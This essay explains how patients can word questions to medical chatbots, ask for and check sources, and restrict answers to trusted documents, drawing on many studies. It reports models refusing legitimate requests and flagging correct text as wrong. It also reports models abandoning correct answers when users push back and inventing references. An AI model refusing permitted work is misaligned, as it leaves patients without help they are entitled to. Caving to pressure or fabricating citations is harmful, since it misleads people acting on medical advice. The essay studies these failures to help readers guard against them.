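A model that flagged every question as possibly wrong would score very well in the Mount Sinai experiment but be irritating or even dangerous to use. It might tell a patient that a real but uncommon drug does not exist, or hedge a clear instruction to go to hospital. To measure this, researchers must include questions that contain no errors. The Mount Sinai vignettes all contained an invented detail, and Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that their questions cannot show whether a model redirects people when it shouldn't.

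The best evidence on this comes from *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026). Premature closure is a doctors' term for settling on a conclusion before having enough information. The researchers tested five models with and without a safety prompt telling them to abstain when uncertain, ask for missing context, escalate urgent cases and refuse unsafe requests. This prompt covers more than a typical warning line. The researchers put it in the system prompt, partly because they expect few users to apply such instructions consistently.

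One test used multiple-choice questions from medical exams, half of which had the correct option removed. The models could abstain, so picking any remaining option on those questions was a mistake. Another test used 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of patient and clinician conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The last used 191 queries that physicians wrote to push models into unsafe answers. The table gives the share of cases in which the two newest models answered when they should have abstained.

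| Test | GPT-5.4: without → with prompt | Claude Opus 4.7: without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| US exam questions with no right option | 64% → 42% | 81% → 65% |
| HealthBench conversations | 21% → 16% | 25% → 19% |
| Physicians' adversarial queries | 74% → 54% | 59% → 51% |

The prompt reduced premature closure in every model on every test, but a great deal remained. Overcorrection was slight for most models. On exam questions that still had a right answer, four of the five models lost an average of one percentage point of accuracy. Grok 3 lost more accuracy on these questions, though it also showed by far the largest improvement on the unanswerable US questions, from 75% to 29%. When HealthBench questions gave enough context for a direct answer, the models asked for clarification or escalated in 3.5% of cases both with and without the prompt.

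The prompt also slightly improved the answers by the physicians' broader criteria, generally by one to three percentage points on HealthBench. In one case, a patient described recurring hand tremors and little else. Without the prompt, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice. With it, the model mentioned the causes briefly, urged the patient to see a clinician and described when to seek emergency care. The score rose from 0.08 to 0.75. Physicians may well prefer the shorter answer, but it is less useful to a patient who wants to understand the possible causes. The study did not involve real patients acting on the advice, so it cannot show whether such answers lead to better decisions.

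Two other studies found more overcorrection, under different conditions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4.1 to find errors in medical texts. With a plain instruction, it often flagged correct sentences, and adding ten worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms only modestly. This suggests that telling a model to find mistakes is riskier than reminding it that there might be some. Chen and colleagues also checked for excessive refusals, but only in models they had trained further on examples of refusing. Of 20 legitimate requests, GPT-4o mini turned down 5 and Llama 3 8B turned down 8. Chen and colleagues regard this as a successful balance because the models explained their refusals, but the refusal rates still seem high.

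Even slight overcorrection could matter, because most questions have no false premise. The 1,103 questions in *MedRedFlag* made up about 3% of the 33,090 usable posts. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because *MedRedFlag* left out posts that relied on missing context. At that rough rate, 33 of every 1,000 questions from a patient group would contain a false premise. If a warning line worked as well as it did for GPT-5 at Mount Sinai, it would prevent about 19 bad answers. If it also made the model wrongly doubt 2% of the other 967 questions, it would create about 19 new ones. With the average reduction of 22 points, the line would prevent only about seven bad answers, and an overcorrection rate of less than 1% would offset that benefit.

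This calculation treats both mistakes as equally harmful, but they usually aren't. A patient who reads an unnecessary "I'm not certain this test exists" can check the hospital's letter in a minute, while an invented rule about when to restart a tablet could injure them. The calculation also assumes that the line has no effect on sound questions, though asking the chatbot to admit uncertainty might prevent some fabricated answers there too. On balance, the line looks worth typing, particularly when the question includes a name or claim the person has only heard second-hand. It makes less sense in a question about symptoms that might be urgent, because a hedged answer could cause delay.

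### Wording the question

Patients can also avoid false premises by leaving their own beliefs out of the question, since the content of a prompt can sway the model. Koopman and Zuccon (2023) asked ChatGPT whether various treatments work. It was right 80% of the time when given only the question, but only 63% of the time when the prompt also included evidence. A patient who pastes in an article and asks whether it is true does something similar. The study tested a much older version of ChatGPT, though, and newer studies find smaller effects.

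In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in their slant, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?", and gave the model the same summaries of clinical trials with both questions. In 72.0% of pairs, the answers to the oppositely slanted questions agreed about what the trials had found.

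When Yun and colleagues put the same positive question to a model twice, the two answers agreed in only 76.2% of pairs, so slanting the question added only about four percentage points of disagreement. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it appeared in all eight models. It grew when the user kept pressing the same view over several messages. In four-message conversations, the slant lowered agreement from 78.4% to 70.7%. Using plain language did not change the effect, so patients do not need medical vocabulary to ask a neutral question.

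The study measured consistency, but two consistent answers can both be wrong. It also did not include a truly neutral version of each question. It counted "Does X work for Y?" as a positive framing, although many people would consider it neutral. The results show that slanted questions can lead to inconsistent answers, but not how much a patient would gain by removing the slant.

The timing of a user's false claim may matter as much as its wording. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 500 medical questions, each paired with a plausible false claim that a physician had checked. The models gave in to the claim 2.53% of the time when the user stated it in the first message, and 6.99% of the time when the user raised it to challenge a correct answer.

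The rates were lower for users who presented themselves as laypeople, at 2.01% and 5.05%. Claiming to be a physician raised the odds that a model would abandon a correct answer to 2.6 times those for a layperson, which is a reason not to pose as a doctor in the hope of getting a more serious reply. Ping and colleagues also found large differences between models. In the challenge condition, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B abandoned correct answers 14.12% of the time, compared with 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B performed best but was also the automatic judge for the whole experiment, which could have favored it, although its verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 480 trials.

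Ping and colleagues note that an earlier test, SycEval, found more sycophancy when the false claim was in the first message. Which of the two conditions produces more sycophancy may therefore depend on the models. Still, a person who gets an unwelcome answer and replies "But my friend was told the opposite" should be suspicious if the model then changes its answer. Asking what evidence would settle the matter puts less pressure on the model than insisting.

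Rates of 2% to 7% are much lower than the 66% at Mount Sinai, probably because the false premises were different. Ping and colleagues took their questions from the websites of the US National Institutes of Health, so the false claims contradicted facts that models are likely to have seen many times, whereas an invented test doesn't contradict any particular fact. This fits the account by Kalai and colleagues, in which models are most reliable on well-documented facts. It also means that a leading question about a common drug is less risky than one about an obscure drug.

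Asking for a short answer may also encourage fabrication. Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, found in its 2025 Phare benchmark that instructions to be concise made many models more prone to hallucination. Its explanation is that correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. The benchmark was not specifically medical and the models are no longer current, so this is only a reason to be wary of adding "keep it brief". Sambara and colleagues saw the opposite problem in long answers, where a one-sentence correction gets lost among paragraphs of advice. A patient could ask the model to start with any errors in the question and then give the details. Asking for simple words is a different request, and these studies give no reason to avoid it.

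Take the woman with high blood pressure and a bad back. She might write:

"My sister says ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril if I leave nine hours between them. That's safe, right? I want to take one tonight."

The question contains an invented rule, a relative who vouches for it, an invitation to agree and a decision that she has all but made. A neutral version would be:

"I take lisinopril for high blood pressure and my back hurts. Can I take ibuprofen, or should I avoid it? Does it matter when I take each one?"

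The new version keeps the necessary facts, her medicine and her complaint, and mentions both possible answers so that the wording favors neither. It still includes timing, because that is what she wants to know about, but no longer mentions the nine hours.

Her question about the "Harlow kidney test" is harder to fix because she can't ask it without the name. But she can present the name as uncertain: "I think the nurse called it a Harlow kidney test. Is there a test with that name, or one that sounds like it?" This wording warns the model of a possible error and asks a neutral question, and she can use it without knowing that the test is made up.

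## Asking for sources

When a patient adds "please give sources" to a question, the result depends mostly on whether the chatbot searches the web. If it does, the model receives real pages and can link to them. If it doesn't, the model writes references the way it writes everything else, by predicting likely text. The same request can therefore produce working links or invented papers, depending on the chatbot and its settings.

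### References from memory

References are easy to imitate because they follow a strict pattern of authors, title, journal, year and pages. But the subject of a back pain trial doesn't reveal who ran it or which page the paper starts on. A model can only guess such details, like the birthdays in the argument by Kalai and colleagues, unless they appeared often enough in its training data. Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Enhancing AI Chatbot Responses in Health Care* that models mix parts of different real references, which would explain why the results look so plausible.

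*Trust, truth and transparency* (Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the effect of asking for references. On 20 August 2025, the researchers asked nine chatbots six common questions about surgery, such as the risks of gallbladder removal, once as written and once with "Please provide references" added. ChatGPT-5, Grok 3 and two versions of DeepSeek gave references only when asked. The share that was fabricated or irrelevant was 1.9% for ChatGPT-5, 10% for DeepSeek R1, 25% for DeepSeek DeepThink and 34% for Grok 3. The other five chatbots cited sources in nearly every answer without being asked, and none of their references was fabricated in either condition. Every fabricated reference in the study therefore appeared because the researchers had asked for references. The percentages are rough, since Grok 3 gave only 29 references.

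Patients may also ask for sources after reading the answer. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, tested this in December 2025 with web search off. They took 20 questions about rosacea, a skin condition, from Quora. After each answer, they asked for full citations for the "specific external references used". This request contained a false premise, because the models had looked nothing up. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 still supplied references for all 20 questions. Several of ChatGPT's lists contained invented references, at rates of 18% to 50% per question, and DeepSeek's rates ran from 10% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions, which is arguably the right response, though it may look unhelpful.

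Telling a model not to invent references does not reliably stop it from doing so. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) turned off web search in three chatbots on 10 March 2026 and asked for references on ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes, with an explicit instruction to avoid fabrication. Of 300 references, 85 (28%) did not exist and 165 (55%), including those 85, contained some error. The fabrication rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. The study did not test the prompt without the instruction, so the instruction may have helped a little. But the prompt also demanded exactly ten recent references per topic, which probably worked against the instruction, because a model that could recall only three real papers would have to either list fewer than ten or make up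 the other seven.

Tiller and colleagues also asked for ten references in an audit published in *BMJ Open*. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, in February 2025 they asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They requested references for the closed questions, which had predefined answers. Ticong (2026) reports in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list for any prompt. The references had a median completeness score of 40%, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. That score measures completeness, not fabrication, so it does not mean that the chatbots invented the other 60%. Tiller and colleagues wrote the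 questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have made the answers look worse than in ordinary use.

Fabricated citations are more common on obscure topics. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (June 2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews with at least 20 citations each. It fabricated 35 of the 176 citations (20%). The rate was 6% for depression, which has a huge literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

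Narrowing the question had a less consistent effect. Reviews of digital treatments had a higher share of fabricated citations than general overviews (24% against 17%), but this difference could be due to chance. The narrower review was clearly worse for binge eating disorder (46% against 17%) and slightly better for body dysmorphic disorder. A patient with a rare condition has more reason to distrust references a chatbot gives from memory than one with a common condition, but it is less clear that a specific question is riskier than a general one.

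Newer models still fabricate references. Linardon and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. In their own study, GPT-4o fabricated 20%, and in the brain injury study, GPT-5.3 fabricated 27%. The topics differ too much for these numbers to show a trend, but they are not evidence that a more capable model can be trusted to cite from memory.

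There is also no good evidence that a more elaborate prompt helps. On 31 July 2024, Vaira and colleagues asked GPT-4o 24 questions about head and neck surgery, with and without a prompt structure called SMART. In this structure, the user states who is asking (Seeker), why (Mission), what role the model should play (AI Role) and what language it should use (Register), and then asks the question (Targeted Question). In the patients' version, the user tells the model to act as the world's leading expert and to rely on recent, solid evidence. GPT-4o fabricated 19 of 109 references (17.4%) without the structure and 10 of 85 (11.8%) with it.

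Vaira and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. A standard test on their counts gives a p-value of roughly 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The structured questions also led to more journal articles and fewer websites and guidelines than the plain ones. Vaira and colleagues think journal articles are harder for a model to cite correctly. If so, the structure may have helped more than the figures suggest. Books may be even harder to cite correctly. In one GPT-5 condition in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of article citations were fully verifiable, compared with 36% of book citations.

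### References from a web search

A web search removes most invented references. In the surgical study, which covered appendicitis, Grok 4 had search on, gave about 15 references per answer and fabricated none. When Seifi and Seyfi turned search off, it fabricated half of its references. Their subject, the monitoring of injured brains, is far less well documented than appendicitis, but search is the most likely reason for most of the gap.

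The details of a reference can still be wrong. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, asked three versions of ChatGPT and three of Gemini for papers on 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine. They repeated the request on three consecutive days and checked all 1,947 references. The two versions with web search did best, but only 51% of references from ChatGPT-4.1 with search and 41% from Gemini 2.5 Pro were accurate. The measure was strict, since one wrong author was enough to fail a reference. Totally false references were less common and made up 0% to 26% of the list, depending on the version and the day.

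Among the smaller errors, a misspelled author's name is harmless if the link works, but a wrong digit in the DOI, the permanent code that identifies a paper online, can take a patient to a different paper. The lists also changed from day to day. For each topic there was one well-known guideline that a good list should have included, but no version cited it correctly on all three days for more than 20% of the topics.

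Other researchers found no fake links. In *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, every link the chatbots gave went to a reputable organisation's site, although some pages had since gone offline. HPV vaccination is heavily documented, so this fits the pattern for familiar topics.

When the links are real, the main risk is that the cited source doesn't support the statement. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of this in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They used an automated system called SourceCheckup to evaluate seven models on 800 medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about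 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

An earlier version of the study, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, explains the method. GPT-4 wrote questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference site UpToDate and the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Each model answered with a list of sources. GPT-4 then split the answer into single statements, and the system downloaded every source and had GPT-4 compare each statement with each source. A statement counted as supported if at least one source backed it. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time. The results for five models, tested in January 2024, were:

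| Model | Links that opened | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Without search, 44% of GPT-4's working links supported nothing in the answer, and for the other three models the figure was about two thirds. With search, it was 4%.

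GPT-4 with search left 31% of its statements unsupported, which sounds worse than what a patient would see. More than a fifth of its answers gave no sources, although the researchers had asked for them, and every statement in those answers presumably counted as unsupported. If those answers were of typical length, they would account for about two thirds of the unsupported statements, and roughly 13% of statements in the answers with sources would be unsupported. A patient can spot missing sources much more easily than a link that does not back the claim. However, the test was lenient because it accepted support from any source in the answer, even if the link next to the statement was the wrong one.

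The type of question also mattered. GPT-4 with search gave fully supported answers to close to 80% of the Mayo Clinic questions but only about 30% of the Reddit questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the Reddit questions covered more varied subjects and may have contained false premises. Patients' own questions are probably more like the Reddit ones.

These models are old. *HalluHard*, the closest thing to a retest on newer models, found that about 30% to 50% of medical claims by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 failed a similar check, even with web search. Its questions were harder, so these rates are not evidence that citation has got worse since GPT-4, but newer models clearly still make unsupported claims.

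### Whether asking makes the answer more accurate

Real references are useful, but patients mainly need correct advice. To test whether asking for sources makes the advice more accurate, researchers would have to ask the same questions with and without that request and grade the answers for errors. None of the audits above did this. Sidhu and colleagues asked the questions both ways but graded only the references. SourceCheckup measured whether the cited sources supported the statements, which doesn't show whether the statements were true. An answer can accurately summarize an outdated page, or make a correct statement and link to a page that doesn't support it.

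The SMART study did not test the effect of asking for sources, because the researchers asked for references in both conditions. The structured prompt raised the median quality score from 24 to 27.5 out of 30, and surgeons rated the answers to patients' questions as more accurate, but these improvements must have come from something else, such as the added context.

Other results suggest that references and accuracy do not always go together. In the rosacea study, a dermatologist graded only the models' first answers, written before the researchers asked for sources. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model least likely to cite sources, had the lowest accuracy score, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for each of the others.

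For *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026), Ying, Zeng and colleagues entered 11 popular search terms about a wrist cartilage injury into four chatbots on 3 August 2026, without asking for sources. Web search was on by default.

| Chatbot | Answers with source links | Answers with inaccurate or misleading statements |
|---|---|---|
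| ChatGPT 5.5 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Copilot | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Perplexity | 11 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The table covers too few answers to establish which chatbot is most accurate. But ChatGPT included hardly any links and made no detected errors, while Copilot included links in almost half of its answers and made several errors. Patients still have a reason to ask for sources, because even in 2026, with search available, two of the most popular chatbots rarely showed where their information came from.

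Asking for sources could improve an answer indirectly by prompting the chatbot to search. Fan and colleagues required their models to cite sources with or without web search, so the large drop in hallucinations they saw with search came from the searching itself. But a request for sources does not always start a search. Wu and colleagues found in January 2024 that their standard request for sources did not make GPT-4 use the web, so they had to tell it explicitly to search with Bing. "Search the web and link to the pages you used" is therefore a better request than "give references". A patient who sees no links in the reply should assume that the references came from memory.

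The timing of the request may matter too. A model that searches before answering can base its answer on what it finds. If the patient asks for sources afterwards, the model may look for pages that seem to fit what it has already written. This is a reason to ask for sources in the first message, though none of these studies compared asking then with asking later.

### Whether references make readers too trusting

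References might also make an answer more convincing without making it better. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that citations can make an answer look traceable, because a list of sources suggests that each claim is supported but often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes doesn't show even that. Patients then have to check the claims themselves, and they may lack the time, language skills or journal access to do so.

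This is an argument, not an experimental result. To test it, researchers could show people the same answer with no references, good references or invented ones, and ask how much they trust it. The audits examined what chatbots wrote, not how readers reacted, so they don't show whether the effect occurs or how large it is.

They do show that how respectable a list of sources looks is a poor guide to whether the sources exist. In the surgical study, three clinicians rated the quality of the sources from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5 scored 2.39, partly because it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. Grok 3 and DeepSeek DeepThink scored 4.28 and 4.37 for their genuine references, but they also had by far the most fabricated ones, including papers with plausible titles and invented addresses on the Mayo Clinic's website. A patient who preferred hospitals and journals to Wikipedia, which is normally sensible,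 would have trusted the lists with the most fabricated references.

If references raise trust regardless of their quality, a patient who asks for them but never opens them could be worse off than one who didn't ask. The answer would be no more accurate, but the patient would be more likely to act on it. The benefit of asking depends largely on checking the references.

### Checking a citation

The woman whose chatbot told her to take ibuprofen and lisinopril nine hours apart asks it for a source. It cites a 2021 trial, with authors, a journal and a DOI, and links to a hospital leaflet about ibuprofen.

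**Does it exist?** She pastes the trial's title, in quotation marks, into a search engine or PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free index of medical papers. If nothing comes up, she can try the authors' names, because models often get one detail of a real paper wrong. She should look for the paper itself, on the journal's site or in an index. A mention in another article's reference list is not enough, because fabricated references have started to get into published research. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, found at least one fabricated reference in roughly 1 of every 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, up from 1 in 2,828 in 2023.

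A dead link is harder to interpret because real pages also move or disappear. Wu and colleagues looked up dead links in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. For each model, they found archived copies for at most 6.5% of the dead links, so most of the pages had probably never existed.

She then opens the DOI and compares the title and authors with those the chatbot gave her. A working DOI alone proves very little. In the mental health study, 21 of the 33 fabricated citations with a DOI led to a real paper on an unrelated subject. A missing DOI is a weak warning sign. In the brain injury study, 54% of the fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 26% of the others.

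In this case the DOI opens a paper about knee surgery, and no search finds the trial. She can discard it.

**Does it support the claim?** The hospital leaflet passes the first two checks because it is real and is about ibuprofen. She searches it in her browser for "hours" and "blood pressure". The leaflet tells people who take blood pressure medicine to speak to a pharmacist before using ibuprofen, and doesn't mention leaving a gap between the two. It doesn't support the nine-hour rule, and its advice conflicts with that rule.

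Real mismatches can be subtler. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an account of SourceCheckup for general readers, describes two. In one answer, GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less of it. In another answer, GPT-4 wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, and cited a paper that concluded the opposite. A patient could catch the second error by reading the paper's conclusion, but would probably need some medical knowledge to catch the first.

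Even a source that supports the claim may not fit the patient. A leaflet for healthy adults may not apply to someone with kidney disease, and a ten-year-old guideline may be out of date. Restricting the chatbot to good sites in advance is a separate precaution with its own problems.

Checking everything in this way would take too long. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, professional reviewers spent 10 to 60 minutes evaluating and fact-checking the chatbot answers for a single review. Asking for references can add to the work. In the surgical study, Perplexity's research mode gave an average of 31 references per answer without the request and 46 with it. A patient would do better to ask for the source of the claim they are about to act on, and open that. If the source fails any of the three checks, the claim could still be true, but the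 chatbot has given no reason to believe it. The woman should ask a pharmacist before she takes the ibuprofen.

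## Restricting the model to trusted sources

Checking references one by one is slow, so many advisers suggest choosing good sources beforehand. A patient can tell the chatbot to use only trusted sources, as Consumer Reports recommends, set a search filter, or paste in a trusted document and ask only about that. These methods change what the model works from in different ways, though advice tends not to distinguish them. The evidence for typing an instruction is much weaker than the evidence for supplying a document.

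### One question, three restrictions

The woman who takes lisinopril wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen and whether the timing matters. She wants the answer to come from her hospital because she trusts it.

She could type "Use only the hospital's website" after her question, which adds one sentence to the text the model receives. If the chatbot doesn't search the web, the model receives nothing from that website and predicts what an answer based on it would look like. The answer might begin "According to the hospital" and then state the invented nine-hour rule. If the chatbot does search, the sentence may influence the search terms or the choice of results, but the model can still receive pages from other sites. She may not be able to tell from the answer whether the chatbot followed the restriction.

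She could instead enter the hospital's web address in a search filter. Software outside the model then discards every result from other sites. The model receives her question and the text of a few hospital pages, which may include the ibuprofen leaflet. The search gives it no blog text to copy, but it can still add information from its training because the filter doesn't control what the model writes.

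Or she could paste the leaflet into the chat with this instruction:

"Answer only from the leaflet below. Copy the sentences you rely on word for word. If the leaflet doesn't answer part of my question, tell me."

She and the model now both have the whole leaflet. A good reply would quote the line telling people on blood pressure medicine to speak to a pharmacist first, and add that the leaflet contains nothing about timing. If the model still gave the nine-hour rule, she could search the leaflet for it in seconds. The model may not see all of a longer document, because the software may cut the file into passages and give the model only the few that best match the question. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, a term that also covers answers based on a web search.

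### Naming a guideline in the prompt

*Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing all three forms. The researchers wrote 30 cases in which an American guideline and one from France, Britain, Canada or Europe recommend different scans. They asked three models which scan to order and told them to use a named guideline. They also tried this on the chatbots' ordinary websites, once with web search on and once with the guideline attached as a PDF. The table gives the share of answers that followed the named guideline, with the share for non-American guidelines in brackets.

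| Model (2025 versions) | Guideline named | Named, with web search | Named, with PDF attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 57% (37%) | 85% (80%) | 95% (90%) |
| Mistral Large | 55% (30%) | 73% (63%) | 87% (80%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% (30%) | 65% (50%) | 90% (87%) |

When the prompt named no guideline, each model gave the American recommendation in 27 of the 30 cases. The models followed a non-American guideline in only 9 to 11 of 30 cases when told to use one. Even a model from the French company Mistral mostly failed to follow them. The study measured whether the models followed the named guideline, not how often they fabricated answers, but they did occasionally invent a scan, such as the "PERRIA scintigraphy" that DeepSeek suggested to confirm brain death.

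Naming a guideline worked much better in a newer study. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* (Eroğlu and Eroğlu, 2026) tested the free web versions of three chatbots in March 2026 on 60 made-up cases of abnormal cervical screening results. The researchers entered each case three times on its own and three times with an instruction to apply a named American guideline and answer in a set format. With the instruction, the share of answers that fully matched the guideline rose from 87% to 98% for GPT-5.3, from 58% to 94% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 38% to 54% for DeepSeek V3.2. Potentially harmful errors fell from 20% to 1% for Gemini, but DeepSeek still made them in a quarter of its answers.

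The chatbots showed no sign of having searched the web, so they were probably relying on their training data, which may explain why the two studies disagree. The cervical guideline is a major American one that probably appeared many times in that data, and in the radiology study too the models followed American guidelines 77% to 87% of the time. The studies may also disagree because the newer models are better. Eroğlu and Eroğlu added the guideline's name and the format together, so some of the improvement may have come from the format. An American patient can expect some benefit from naming a well-known guideline, but a British patient has less reason to expect a benefit from typing "use only NHS advice".

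Neither study counted invented references, but Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) did in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*. They told seven models to answer from trusted guidelines, such as those of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN), and to list their sources. In the last run, in November 2024, GPT-4o answered 60% of the questions correctly, but 42% of its answers contained a source that was at least partly made up. GPT-4 Turbo often avoided inventing sources by citing only an organization. In 62% of its answers, it wrote something like "according to AAN" without naming a document that a patient could check.

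Demanding more precise references doesn't solve this. When *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) required a PubMed ID for every claim about rare diseases, Claude Opus 4.6 gave IDs that belonged to real papers, but only 15% of those papers were clinically relevant.

### Filtering the search

The Düsseldorf neurologists then tested a technical filter. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (2025), Masanneck and three co-authors put the same 130 questions to three versions of Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. Half the questions asked for facts from AAN guidelines, and half described a patient and asked what to do. Sonar, the basic version, and Sonar-Pro, which could take in more source text, both ran on Meta's Llama 3.3. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro ran on DeepSeek-R1.

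On 18 March 2025, each version answered every question four times with the open web and four times with the search limited to aan.com and neurology.org. The researchers also tested OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that draws only on medical literature. Two neurologists rated all 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

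| Perplexity version | Correct, open web | Correct, filtered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | 17.7 points |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | 7.9 points |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | 7.8 points |

These are useful gains from changing one setting. The weakest version gained most, perhaps because it was worst at telling good sources from poor ones. Sonar's answers had half the odds of a higher rating when they cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal, while Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's ratings did not vary significantly with source quality. If stronger models are better at ignoring poor sources, restricting sources may help less with the chatbots people use now. The test does not appear to have been repeated on current models.

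The paper also reports that the filter halved the variability of the answers, but the evidence for this is weaker. With unfiltered Sonar, the ratings varied across the four attempts for 32.5% of questions. The paper compares this with 13.3% for filtered Sonar-Pro, so the difference reflects a better version of the chatbot as well as the filter. The group's earlier study has a cleaner comparison, but it tested giving the chatbot documents rather than filtering its sources. GPT-4o's ratings varied on 33 of the 130 questions when it answered from memory and on 15 when it had the guidelines.

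Correctness is also a different measure from fabrication. An answer could count as wrong for being very incomplete or missing the question, and as correct despite minor errors in reasoning. The researchers did not analyse hallucinations, because none of the systems invented sources to any meaningful extent, even on the open web. In the two stronger versions, the share of wrong answers hardly changed. The filter mostly turned incomplete or slightly flawed answers into correct ones, so it improved answers but has not been shown to reduce fabrication.

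My main doubt is whether patients could choose the right sites themselves. The researchers wrote the questions from AAN guidelines and then restricted the search to the sites that publish them, whereas a patient seldom knows in advance which site has the answer. Masanneck and his colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the benefit must have come from good sources in general, because OpenEvidence performed similarly with a much broader library. I don't find this very convincing, because OpenEvidence got 82.5% right, which is closer to the two stronger Perplexity versions' scores without the filter than with it.

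In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* (2025), Wang reports that hallucinations fell by about 15% on average across four models, including GPT-4, in 2024 tests of a system with a list of 200 approved sites. But the system also rewrote the questions, searched its own medical database and checked the facts before answering, so the list may account for little of the reduction.

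The neurologists set their filter through Perplexity's API, an interface for programmers, but patients can now set a similar one themselves, at least in ChatGPT. In February 2026, OpenAI added a site filter to deep research, a ChatGPT mode that spends longer searching and writes a report. Paying users got it first and free users were due to get it within days, according to Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026). The user selects "Sites", then "Manage sites", and enters the addresses, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. To limit the search to these sites, the option to prioritize them while still searching the rest of the web must stay off.

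Availability depends on the user's plan and country, and OpenAI recommends ordinary search or chat when time is critical. So someone asking a quick question in a standard chat will probably type the restriction as a request.

### Answering from a document

Supplying the source text has the strongest evidence, and researchers measured fabrication when testing it. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about the German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without passages from it. Both times, the system prompt told the models to refer to current guidelines and be open about uncertainty. The comparison therefore shows what the passages add for someone who already gives these instructions.

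The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the guideline or established knowledge, or invented specifics. The rate fell from 42% to 4% on average, and from 28% to 4% for GPT-5. When they gave DeepSeek-V3.2 exactly the right section, the closest match to pasting in the right leaflet, the rate was zero. But GPT-5's accuracy score rose by only 0.3 points out of 5, which could be due to chance. In the filter study, by contrast, correctness improved, but nobody measured fabrication.

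The size of the drop depends on who grades the answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded them against answers taken from the guideline. In an earlier round graded by human experts, a custom version of ChatGPT that held the whole guideline as a PDF hallucinated in 7.3% of its answers. Three of the four models without the guideline had lower rates, including Mistral Small, whose rate was only 1.3% in the experts' grading but 36% in Claude's. Vollmer and colleagues prefer Claude's figures, partly because the experts could nearly always tell which answers had used the guideline. Still, a gap that large is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

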